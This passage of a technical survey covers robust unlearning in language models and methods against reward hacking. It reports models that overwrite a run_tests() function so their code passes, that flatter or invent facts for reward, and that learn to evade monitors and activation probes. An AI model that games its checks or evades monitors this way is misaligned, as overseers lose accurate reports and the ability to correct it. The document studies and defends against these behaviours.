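The test has two known weaknesses. It can make unlearning look better than it is when the facts come from recent fine-tuning. When the model had just learned invented birthdays, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. The test can also miss knowledge that the model hides separately for each fact, since retraining on T would then undo the hiding only for T. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by teaching the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, freezing that half, and unlearning some of the birthdays in the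 second half while retaining others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge in this model, but it might miss it in a model that hides each fact in a different layer.

### Why suppressing is easier than erasing

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable. It tends to damage everything else, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

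L = −L_forget + αL_retain

Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard as the unwanted text becomes unlikely. It multiplies each example's gradient by

2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original one, and β is a constant. The factor starts at 1. With β = 0.5, it is about 0.06 once the text has become a thousand times less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. It pushes the activations that the forget set produces toward a random vector and holds those of the retain set near their original values.

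None of these losses depends on how the model comes to fail, and gradient descent has a reason to prefer suppression. Suppose a model stores 30 facts. Each has its own weight sᵢ = 5 in favour of the right answer, and one shared weight w, initially 0, affects all 30 answers:

scoreᵢ = sᵢ + w

Gradient ascent lowers the sum of the scores, which changes 30 times as fast with w as with any single sᵢ. When every score reaches 0, w has fallen to −4.84, while each sᵢ is still 4.84. About 97% of the apparent forgetting comes from the single suppressor w.

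Now someone retrains the model on three of the facts until their scores are back at 5. The shared weight rises by 3.75, so the scores of the other 27 facts rise from 0 to 3.75, even though none of them was in the training data. Deeb and Roger observed this pattern.

Facts in real models overlap in a similar way. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that a weight update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned, 84% as strongly, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An update can make the word "Paris" less likely in many ways, most of which involve representations shared with other facts.

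### Looking for suppressors

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, searched unlearned models for such suppressors, which they call spurious unlearning neurons. They measured each neuron's influence on an answer with an attribution score, its activation times the gradient:

Aᵢ = hᵢ × ∂P(y|x)/∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation and P(y|x) the probability of answer y to question x. A positive score means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it makes the answer less likely. Each neuron has a score at every position in the input, so Yang and colleagues used the largest one for its positive influence and the smallest one for its negative influence. They then compared these before and after unlearning, averaging over the forget set:

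D⁺ = mean(max A before − max A after)

D⁻ = mean(min A before − min A after)

D⁺ measures how much positive influence a neuron has lost, which indicates erasure, and D⁻ measures how much negative influence it has gained, which indicates suppression. The two are measured separately because a single total would count both as successful unlearning.

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models. The main dataset, FaithUn, has 664 three-option questions about 200 celebrities, which the models could already answer from their original training. The forget set was 5% of these, or about 33 questions. Most of the unlearning methods added much more negative influence than the positive influence they removed. Gradient difference reduced positive influence only in the last layers. The suppressors were mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each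 position in the text reads from the others. Changes there can cut the connection between a celebrity's name and the place where the answer should appear.

Yang and colleagues also decoded the intermediate layers to see whether the right answer was more likely there than a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer was more likely in only about 20% of comparisons in some layers, compared with the 50% expected from a model with no knowledge. Always choosing the less likely answer would give the right answer about 80% of the time, so those layers still contained the information.

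### Penalizing suppressors

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

L + λ Σ (Aᵢ,ₜ − Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²

The sum covers only parameters whose attribution is negative, and t counts training steps. To save computation, the method calculates each weight's attribution as the weight times its gradient. The penalty discourages strengthening suppressors without discouraging reductions in positive influence. The penalty strength λ needs tuning. On FaithUn, a λ of 0.0001 left the model vulnerable to relearning, 0.001 worked, and 0.01 began to damage other knowledge.

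The penalty compares each attribution with its value one step earlier, so it slows the growth of suppressors without limiting how large they can get. If a negative attribution moves from 0 to −5 in a single step, the squared change is 25. If it gets there in 100 equal steps, the squared changes add up to 0.25.

For the relearning test, Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy on the forget set fell to 33%, the rate expected from guessing. They kept only the questions the model now got wrong, so accuracy started at zero. Then they retrained the model on 10% or 30% of these questions and recorded its highest accuracy on the rest, averaged over three runs. KLUE, in the table, is an earlier method that updates only 10% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers.

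| Method | Llama, questions to retain | Llama, retrained on 10% | Llama, retrained on 30% | Qwen, retrained on 10% | Qwen, retrained on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 27.8% | 42.9% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.3% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| KLUE | 81.7% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
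| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |

SSIUU is gradient difference with the penalty added, so gradient difference is the fairest comparison for the penalty. On Llama, the penalty had a large effect, reducing regained accuracy from 48.1% to 14.8%. But NPO reached 18.3% without penalizing suppressors. The test used 20 to 30 questions, so the 3.5-point gap between NPO and SSIUU equals about one question. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that even in a relearning test with 400 questions, the gap between two methods varied across training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

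On Llama, SSIUU's advantage over NPO is that it keeps more of the knowledge that was not meant to be removed. The results on Qwen favour it more clearly, although the model could again answer almost 30% of the questions after the longer retraining. On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, SSIUU again did better than gradient difference after retraining on 10% of the forget set. The model reproduced 31.8% of the reference answer with SSIUU and 45.4% with gradient difference. After retraining on ordinary instructions, the figure was 21% for both.

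NPO's good result may reflect a weak test, since 10% of the remaining questions is only two or three. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 80% of the forget set for 100 passes, using questions about cyberattacks. NPO had lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 23.9%, and retraining raised it to 57.1%. A method that resists retraining on a few examples can therefore still fail when there are a few hundred. Yang and colleagues retrained on at most 30% of the forget set, so their results do not show how SSIUU would do in the harder test.

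### Updating only the parameters that store the fact

If suppressors form in the query and key matrices, an obvious restriction is to freeze attention. KLUE effectively does this by applying gradient difference only to feed-forward neurons. On both Llama and Qwen, its models regained more of the knowledge than models trained with unrestricted gradient difference. This suggests that when attention is frozen, training can still hide the knowledge through changes elsewhere in the model, although KLUE also differs from the unrestricted method in other ways that may have contributed to the result.

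*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) restricted updates to the components that look up facts, and reported that this made unlearning more robust to reworded questions and to relearning. When a language model recalls a fact, these components retrieve stored information about the subject, and later ones carry the answer to the output. Methods that search for the components that most affect the output tend to select the later ones. Changing those can block one route to the answer while leaving the stored fact available through others.

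Such a restriction relies on knowing where the fact is. A second attribution method can't confirm the location, because the two methods could agree and both be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included profiles of invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and masked gradients so that each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

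They then measured whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the true location shows more sign of unlearning than a random one from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no relationship. In the smaller model, the best ordinary method, an NPO variant called SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses. But it suppressed the addresses almost as well as gradient difference restricted to the correct weights, which scored 0.915. This is stronger evidence of hiding than attribution can give, because the experimenters knew where the information was.

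The restricted version also leaked the fewest email addresses after further fine-tuning. On phone and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted relearning equally well. The comparison also lacks a matched control, such as gradient difference restricted to an equally large random set of weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the location. The result supports restricting updates when the location is known, which for ordinary models it is not. (Developers who can plan ahead may instead route such knowledge into deletable parameters during training.)

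### Leaving general representations alone

One can also restrict unlearning by what it must not disturb. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, introduced disruption masking, which compares the unlearning gradient gᵤ with the gradient gᵣ of the loss on the retain set. It keeps gᵤ for a weight only where the two have the same sign:

gᵤ ← gᵤ if sign(gᵤ) = sign(gᵣ), otherwise 0

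A step of −ηgᵤ changes the retain loss by about −ηgᵤgᵣ for each weight. This change is negative when the signs match, so to a first approximation every permitted update lowers the retain loss or leaves it unchanged. A running average of gᵣ makes the mask less dependent on a single batch. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, the full method did 40% better than an earlier robust method, and removing the mask eliminated most of that advantage. However, Sondej and colleagues did not keep the retraining facts separate from the test facts, so retraining may have taught the model some of the returned knowledge again.

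Masking single weights also doesn't prevent all disruption. When Sondej and Yang unlearned the fact about Paris, the disruption of the fact about Madrid was 33% as large as the intended effect when they masked single weights, and 5% when they masked entire rows and columns.

This led them to projection. In a linear layer, the update from one position in the text is the output gradient g times the input activation a, or −ηgaᵀ. Their method, CIR, removes common directions from both before multiplying them:

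ΔW = −η(I − UUᵀ)g[(I − VVᵀ)a]ᵀ

The columns of V are the mean activation and the 24 directions in which activations vary most, and U contains the mean gradient and the corresponding 36 directions for gradients. This is the block-list projection that Chavan and colleagues used against forgetting, with different blocked directions. What remains should be specific to the facts in the forget set. CIR applies the result as a plain gradient step instead of using Adam, which could bring the blocked directions back.

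Sondej and Yang also had to close a shortcut in the loss. An earlier method lowered the cosine similarity between a model's current and original activations, but a model can do that without removing anything. For example, adding (0, 10) to an original activation of (1, 0) reduces the cosine similarity from 1 to about 0.1 but leaves the original component in place. They instead used the dot product, which stays at 1 after this addition, and applied it to the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

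They argue that damage to general abilities predicts how much relearning can recover. In 50 runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning done after the loss on the retain set had risen by more than 0.1%. They think retraining repairs the damaged general representations because the attacker's data also contains them. They report that CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy at least 30 times as much as the best baseline did.

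Xiao and colleagues retested CIR in 2026 on the same model, using questions about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The table gives accuracy just after unlearning and after retraining on 80% of the facts, both measured on the other 20%. Guessing gives 25%. "Feed-forward loss" is the dot-product loss of Sondej and Yang.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
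|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| Feed-forward loss | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR's robustness thus depends on which loss it is used with. It barely helped with RMU, but with its own loss it prevented most of the recovery in biology. Even then, 17 points returned on the cyber questions, although the loss on general text had risen by only 0.1%, so staying within that limit does not guarantee robustness. Part of the recovery may not be knowledge, since Sondej and Yang noticed that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cyber questions on which retraining helped, compared with 14% of the others.

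MCU, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, removes the most common directions from the activations before computing the loss. Their analysis predicts that after T steps of retraining, the recovered share of a change along one direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then when 90% of the change along the first has returned, only 2.3% has returned along the second. They also ran a matched control. Removing 32 random directions instead of the 32 most common ones left accuracy on the cyber questions at 37.6% after relearning, compared with 31.6%. Combining CIR with a technique that makes the loss less sensitive to small weight changes did even better on those questions, at 28.5%, but worse than MCU on biology.

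The formula describes slow recovery, which is weaker than erasure, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Adam enlarges small gradients, so it may speed up recovery along the slow directions. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image generator. Its method was designed to delay relearning under gradient descent, but it was no harder to reverse than other methods when the attacker used Adam.

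Several other recent methods did not withstand relearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses curvature estimates related to the Fisher information to shape its updates. Its models resisted fine-tuning on general text better than others did, but nearly all their accuracy on hazardous biology could return within 200 steps. Reapplying the unlearning update after each fine-tune takes little compute for a developer who controls the model, but this doesn't help once the weights are public. The unlearning in *BLADE* (2026), which uses low-rank changes, also weakened when its developers retrained on the forget set, though such a test may simply teach the facts again.

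A model may also recover little in a relearning test because unlearning ruined it altogether. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this for some models, while RMU and a variant regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Interpreting a relearning result therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy on everything else.

CIR and MCU also assume that the unwanted knowledge is rare and that common directions do not encode it. Sondej and Yang warn that these assumptions may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations occur throughout ordinary text.

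### Hiding that attribution does not see

SSIUU penalizes negative influence, so it matters whether a model can hide knowledge without any. In the example with 30 facts, suppose that the shared weight multiplies instead of adding:

scoreᵢ = g × sᵢ

With g = 1 and each sᵢ = 5, the sum of the scores changes 150 times as fast with g as with any single sᵢ. Gradient ascent therefore mostly closes the gate g and leaves the stored facts almost intact. When g reaches 0, the attribution of each stored fact, sᵢ × g, is also 0, so no positive influence remains and no negative influence has appeared. By the measures in *Erase or Hide?* this would be perfect erasure, and the SSIUU penalty would have been zero throughout.

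Transformers contain many such gates, both in attention and in the feed-forward layers of models like Llama. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning makes circuits dormant in this way, so gradients can no longer reach them. Their method therefore trains a copy of the model to relearn the forget set and takes the unlearning gradients from the copy, where the circuits are active again. This step improved robustness on questions about hazardous biology, which fits their explanation but does not prove it.

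Attribution has another limitation because it measures effects on a probability. With two possible answers, the gradient of the probability P is P(1 − P) times the gradient of the underlying score. That factor falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.01 at P = 0.01, so as an answer becomes unlikely, the attributions of all neurons shrink, even those whose effect on the score hasn't changed. This shrinkage makes the large amount of added negative influence that Yang and colleagues found more striking, but it also means that some of the lost positive influence may not be erasure.

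Yang and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that SSIUU erases knowledge. In the unlearned model's intermediate layers, the right answer was about as likely as a wrong one, as expected if the knowledge were gone. But suppressing the knowledge earlier in the network would have the same effect, and Deeb and Roger note that similar measurements found little knowledge in RMU models even though other attacks could still extract it. Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between attributions before and after retraining. This shows that retraining changed little, but attributions are the same kind of measurement that SSIUU's penalty controls.

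The relearning results are better evidence, because if one gate hid all the facts, retraining on a few of them would quickly reopen it. SSIUU's low scores are therefore evidence against a shared gate, at least on Llama. They provide little evidence about whether each fact has its own gate, which neither attribution nor the relearning test would detect.

Testing SSIUU on planted knowledge, as in LACUNA, would show directly whether it changes the weights that store a fact. Another option is the adaptive test that Xiao and colleagues ran on other methods. Their attacker knew how the methods worked and had the original model, and retrained each unlearned model to reproduce the original activations on 80% of the facts. On the remaining cyber questions, accuracy recovered to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 35.8% for the feed-forward loss with CIR, and 28.7% when they added MCU.

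## Restricting updates when the reward can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. This score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted but is usually impractical to compute for every answer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it. In unlearning, developers start with examples of the knowledge they want to remove. In reinforcement learning, the model discovers the hack during training, so developers who want to block it in advance have to do so without knowing what it will be.

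### A loophole in a coding environment

*Steering RL Training* (2025), by a team that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, presents an open environment in which reward hacking arises without encouragement. The language model Qwen3-4B writes solutions to programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will check them. The model's code can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. A solution that passes the check earns 3 points, and correct formatting earns another 0.5.

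Before training, the model overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps it hacked 79% of the time on new problems, and another 14% of the time it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. The team varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model had not just memorized one name. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, while others printed results without checking them or tested only the examples given in the problem.

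A rare hack can spread quickly because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers. It gives each answer an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward and the mean covers all answers to the same prompt. The update then raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. In this environment the model writes 16 answers per problem. If 15 fail and earn 0.5 each while one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5, the hack's advantage is almost 4 and each failure's is about −0.25. On a problem that the model cannot solve, a single hack therefore dominates the update.

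### What a KL penalty leaves open

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty toward the reference model. As described earlier, the best model under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, derives what this means for any two outputs a and b:

p(a)/p(b) = [p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

This formula contains only the original probabilities and the proxy rewards. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference, but it penalizes a move toward a hack as much as an equally large move toward a correct solution. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts and overwrites the tests in 9 of 10,000. Both receive the same reward, so the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty produces nine hacks for every correct solution, whatever the value of β.

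A strong enough penalty would keep both rare. Take a problem that the model cannot solve at all and on which it hacks 0.09% of the time. With 3 points at stake, the best model under the penalty hacks half the time at β = 0.43 and almost always at β = 0.1. The ordinary KL penalties in the experiments below have coefficients between 0.001 and 0.15. (Those experiments scale their rewards differently, so the comparison is rough.)

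In practice, training software estimates the penalty token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for each token is about β times the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. A hack therefore receives only a small penalty if most of its tokens are ordinary. Once the model has written the first line of a new run_tests(), the rest is plain Python that the reference model would probably have written too.

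Applying the KL penalty to the prompt instead of the answer may work better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalized only changes in the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens and left its answers unrestricted. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where they reached up to 100% under ordinary training, and true accuracy was as good or better. The paper also found that swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking. This suggests that the model comes to represent the task differently as it learns to hack, and that a penalty on the prompt interferes with that change.

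### Preferring flat optima

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize steepness instead of distance. They assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards, so if two answers are at most δ apart, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, where L is a constant. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some K > Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair.

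The usual way to measure such errors treats rewards as predictions of human preferences. A reward function R predicts that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's loss on these predictions exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

where P is the probability that two of the model's answers form such a pair. For example, suppose that changing the brackets in an answer alters its true reward by at most 0.5 but its proxy reward by more than 3. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.02.

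At a flat maximum, small changes to the weights barely lower the reward. They also produce similar answers, so a model at a flat maximum should rarely produce pairs of similar answers with very different proxy scores. The proof assumes continuous actions with random noise around them, such as a robot's movements, so it applies to text only by analogy.

To steer training toward flat maxima, Ackermann and colleagues add (γ/2)‖g‖² to the loss, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. They estimate the effect by taking a tiny trial step, computing a second gradient g′ there, and using

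g ← g + γ(g′ − g)/ε

with ε = 0.001 as the size of the trial step. The true gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty has to act on the way there, by making steep slopes costly.

They tested it on language models of the Qwen2.5 family. In one experiment, the reward came from a model trained to predict which of two answers another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, would choose. The table gives the win rate for this experiment, which is how often GPT-4.1 Nano chose the trained model's answer over a reference answer. In the other experiments, the models solved school mathematics problems, and the reward came either from an exact check of the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had access to the right answer.

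| Regularization | Preferences, 3B model | Exact check, 0.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, models learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding unnecessary brackets and invented tags. The larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The gradient grew just as the reward hacking began. The KL penalty prevented the collapse but slowed learning where the reward was an exact check.

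A second experiment supports the link between steepness and proxy errors. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. In a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, the gradient's length, the sharpness of the solution and the proxy's errors fell together late in each interval, and the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, resetting the reference i times is equivalent to dividing the penalty weight β by i, but no fixed β did as well. The resets made no difference in one larger model.

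Part of gradient regularization's advantage over the KL penalty may come from tuning. The researchers used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty. They tuned the rate for each method in the preference experiments, but in the mathematics experiments they tried the higher rate only with gradient regularization and with no regularization.

They also warn that the method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. The run_tests() loophole looks like such a maximum. A replacement function earns full reward whether it returns at once, prints a message or checks an easy example, so neighbouring answers all score equally well. A penalty on steepness does not push the optimizer away from such a hack once it has found one.

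### Allowing only directions learned from clean data

A restriction can exclude hacks of that kind only if it uses some information about which changes are good. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) get this information from a short training run on clean data. They then use an allow-list projection to keep reinforcement learning within the directions of that run.

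They begin with the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it by singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input h, the first term adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the layer's output, so v₁ determines which inputs trigger the change and u₁ determines what it adds. Deng and colleagues compared u₁ at steps 20 and 80 of reinforcement learning. In a run without hacking, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower and fell below 0.1 in some layers. This shows that the update changes direction when hacking takes over, although learning a legitimate new skill might also change its direction.

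For the projection, they train the model for a few steps on clean examples with ordinary supervised learning, and keep the K leading output directions u₁ to u_K as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, each matrix's gradient G becomes

G ← UΛUᵀG

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the singular values. If the singular values are 5, 3 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With K = 1 and a matrix of 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the optimizer can adjust 2,000 combinations of weights instead of 4 million.

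The test used Qwen2.5-3B and 24,379 mathematics problems with a planted loophole. Each prompt contains the right answer disguised as a problem ID (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*). The true reward is the model's score when the loophole is absent. SAM, in the table, is another method that looks for flat optima.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
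|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both methods that look for flat optima only postponed the collapse. One would expect this if the hack is a flat maximum, since copying the ID works on every problem and with almost any wording around it.

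The projection gives much better results, but at the higher ranks it only delays gaming of the reward. Under plain training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With K = 1 it had not reached that level after 400 steps, while K = 5 and K = 10 prevented this only until about step 200. The batch settings imply about 256 problems per step, so two passes through the data take about 190 steps. The table's last column therefore stops just before step 200.

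It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the choice of directions. Deng and colleagues report no comparison with random directions and no control for the size of the updates. The projection discards most of the gradient and, through the weights in Λ, shrinks some of what is left. A model that changes slowly for any reason will take longer to find a loophole and will keep its true reward in the meantime. A lower learning rate, or an equal number of random directions like those Shin and colleagues used, would have served as a matched control. (If the optimizer is Adam, its rescaling would undo much of the shrinkage, but it would also let some movement leak out of the allowed directions.)

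The method assumes that clean data are available, which the other methods in the table do not need, and that the hack lies outside the directions learned from those data. The second assumption is doubtful here because the projection restricts only what a layer adds to its output, not which inputs trigger the addition. Clean training presumably strengthens some output direction u that leads the model to state its final answer. The optimizer could keep u and learn a new input direction v, so that the problem ID, rather than the result of a calculation, triggers the answer. Allowing more directions creates more such combinations, which would explain why the restriction failed sooner at higher ranks.

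### Changing what the model learns from

A developer can also leave the parameters free and change which answers the optimizer learns from. *Steering RL Training* compares several such interventions that rely on a monitor to flag suspected hacks. One deducts 3 points from each flagged answer, and another leaves flagged answers out of the update. The monitor was either a perfect one based on the real tests, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), or another language model acting as judge. Each combination had three training runs, and a run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions in any training step. Percentages in the table are the share of answers that were hacks after training, which was 79% without intervention.

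| Monitor | Points deducted | Flagged answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe | 0%, no run hacked | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Judge | no run above 20% | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

Even with a perfect monitor, leaving hacks out of the training updates did not quite eliminate them. Answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests still passed and became more common, so the model kept overwriting tests. Deducting points discouraged the overwriting itself.

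The deduction has to be large enough to make up for the hacks that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses a share m of hacks, the deduction must exceed 3/(1 − m), or a hack will still earn more on average than a failed answer. At m = 0.1 the threshold is 3.33, so a deduction of 3 was too small. When the team flipped 10% of the perfect monitor's labels, hacking appeared in one of three runs, and the average rate was 15%. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training but still did better, perhaps because it also reacted to early signs of hacking. Less accurate monitors reduced coding ability because they also flag answers that don't hack.

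Wong and Engels's later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), added environments that reward flattery in medical conversations and invented facts in biographies. They found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, and that monitors which pass more information to the model through the reward suppress hacking better but are evaded more often. Work on GRAFT, a method for confining unwanted learning, likewise found that models trained with penalties learn the hacks that go undetected. With improved monitors, some interventions reduced hacking in the new environments to its level before training. Other models may be harder to control, since EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models generalize hacking from one coding problem to others much less readily than OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS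 models.

A monitor need not be trained on examples of hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted the run_tests() environment for two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest effort, and took the average difference between the activations as a shortcut direction. An answer's score is the component of its activations along this direction, and z is that score relative to the other answers, in standard deviations. Answers with an above-average score have their reward reduced before GRPO computes the advantages:

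r′ = r(1 − ασ(z)) if z > 0

The strength α strongly affects how often the model hacks. A hack that earns 3.5 points and has z = 1 keeps 0.94 points at α = 1, which is still more than the 0.5 for a failed answer. At α = 2, its reward falls to −1.6. Accordingly, Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. But because σ(z) exceeds one half whenever z is positive, α = 2 makes the reward negative for every answer with an above-average score, including correct ones.

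| Method | Phi: hacks | Phi: problems solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Remove the direction while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtract a fixed multiple of z from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reduce the reward in proportion, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Train without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

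The second row is a case of displacement. Wu and Tang deleted the shortcut component from the activations when the model generated training answers, but not when they calculated the gradient. They attribute the weak result to this choice, since the parameters could still change in ways that bypassed the blocked direction. Discounting the reward removes the incentive to use the shortcut as well as one of the routes to it.

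The shortcut direction may not stay informative when a model is penalized for its score, because the model then gains from hacks that score low. The direction was nearly identical before and after ordinary reinforcement learning (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), but neither of the trained models in that comparison had been penalized this way.

Hacking also depends on whether models can earn reward in other ways. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models first tried to rewrite the tests, but failed because their solutions did not pass the rewritten tests. They then attempted honest solutions for about 15 steps before returning to hacking with functions that only printed a success message. The models returned to hacking sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. Wong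 and Engels also found that adding easier problems can reduce hacking. As a precaution, this may take developers less effort than any restriction on the weights.

Gradients can also help select which answers to train on. Deng and colleagues remove parts of every answer's gradient, while Wang and colleagues compute each answer's gradient on small adapters, compress it, and use it to sort the answers into two clusters. Someone then inspects 16 answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks. On coding problems with a planted hint, this method detected hacks with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. Filtering the training examples this way reduced hacking, but detection got worse once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, so filtering has to start early.

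*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that tests each suspicious experience before an agent learns from it. The method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and rejects the experience if a frozen estimate of long-term reward is lower for the copy trained with it. If that estimate is never off by more than ε, the copy trained with an accepted experience can be at most 2ε worse in true reward than the copy trained without it. In seven simulated games and robot tasks, agents using the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Like the projection, the method needs clean data to start from, and Opryshko and colleagues did not test it on language models.

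### When the reward comes from the model's activations

Some developers go further and use a detector's output as the reward. For example, a probe may find signs in the activations that a sentence is false, and training can reward the model for answers in which the probe finds none. If the probe reads the model being trained, the reward for an answer y is D(h_θ(y)), where h_θ(y) are the activations and D is the detector. Training can then raise the reward by changing the text, or by changing the weights θ so that the same text produces different activations. The second change leaves the behaviour as it was and only makes the detector miss it. GRPO as usually implemented does not differentiate through D, so it reinforces text and changes the activations only as a side effect, but those side effects can still make the probe less accurate.

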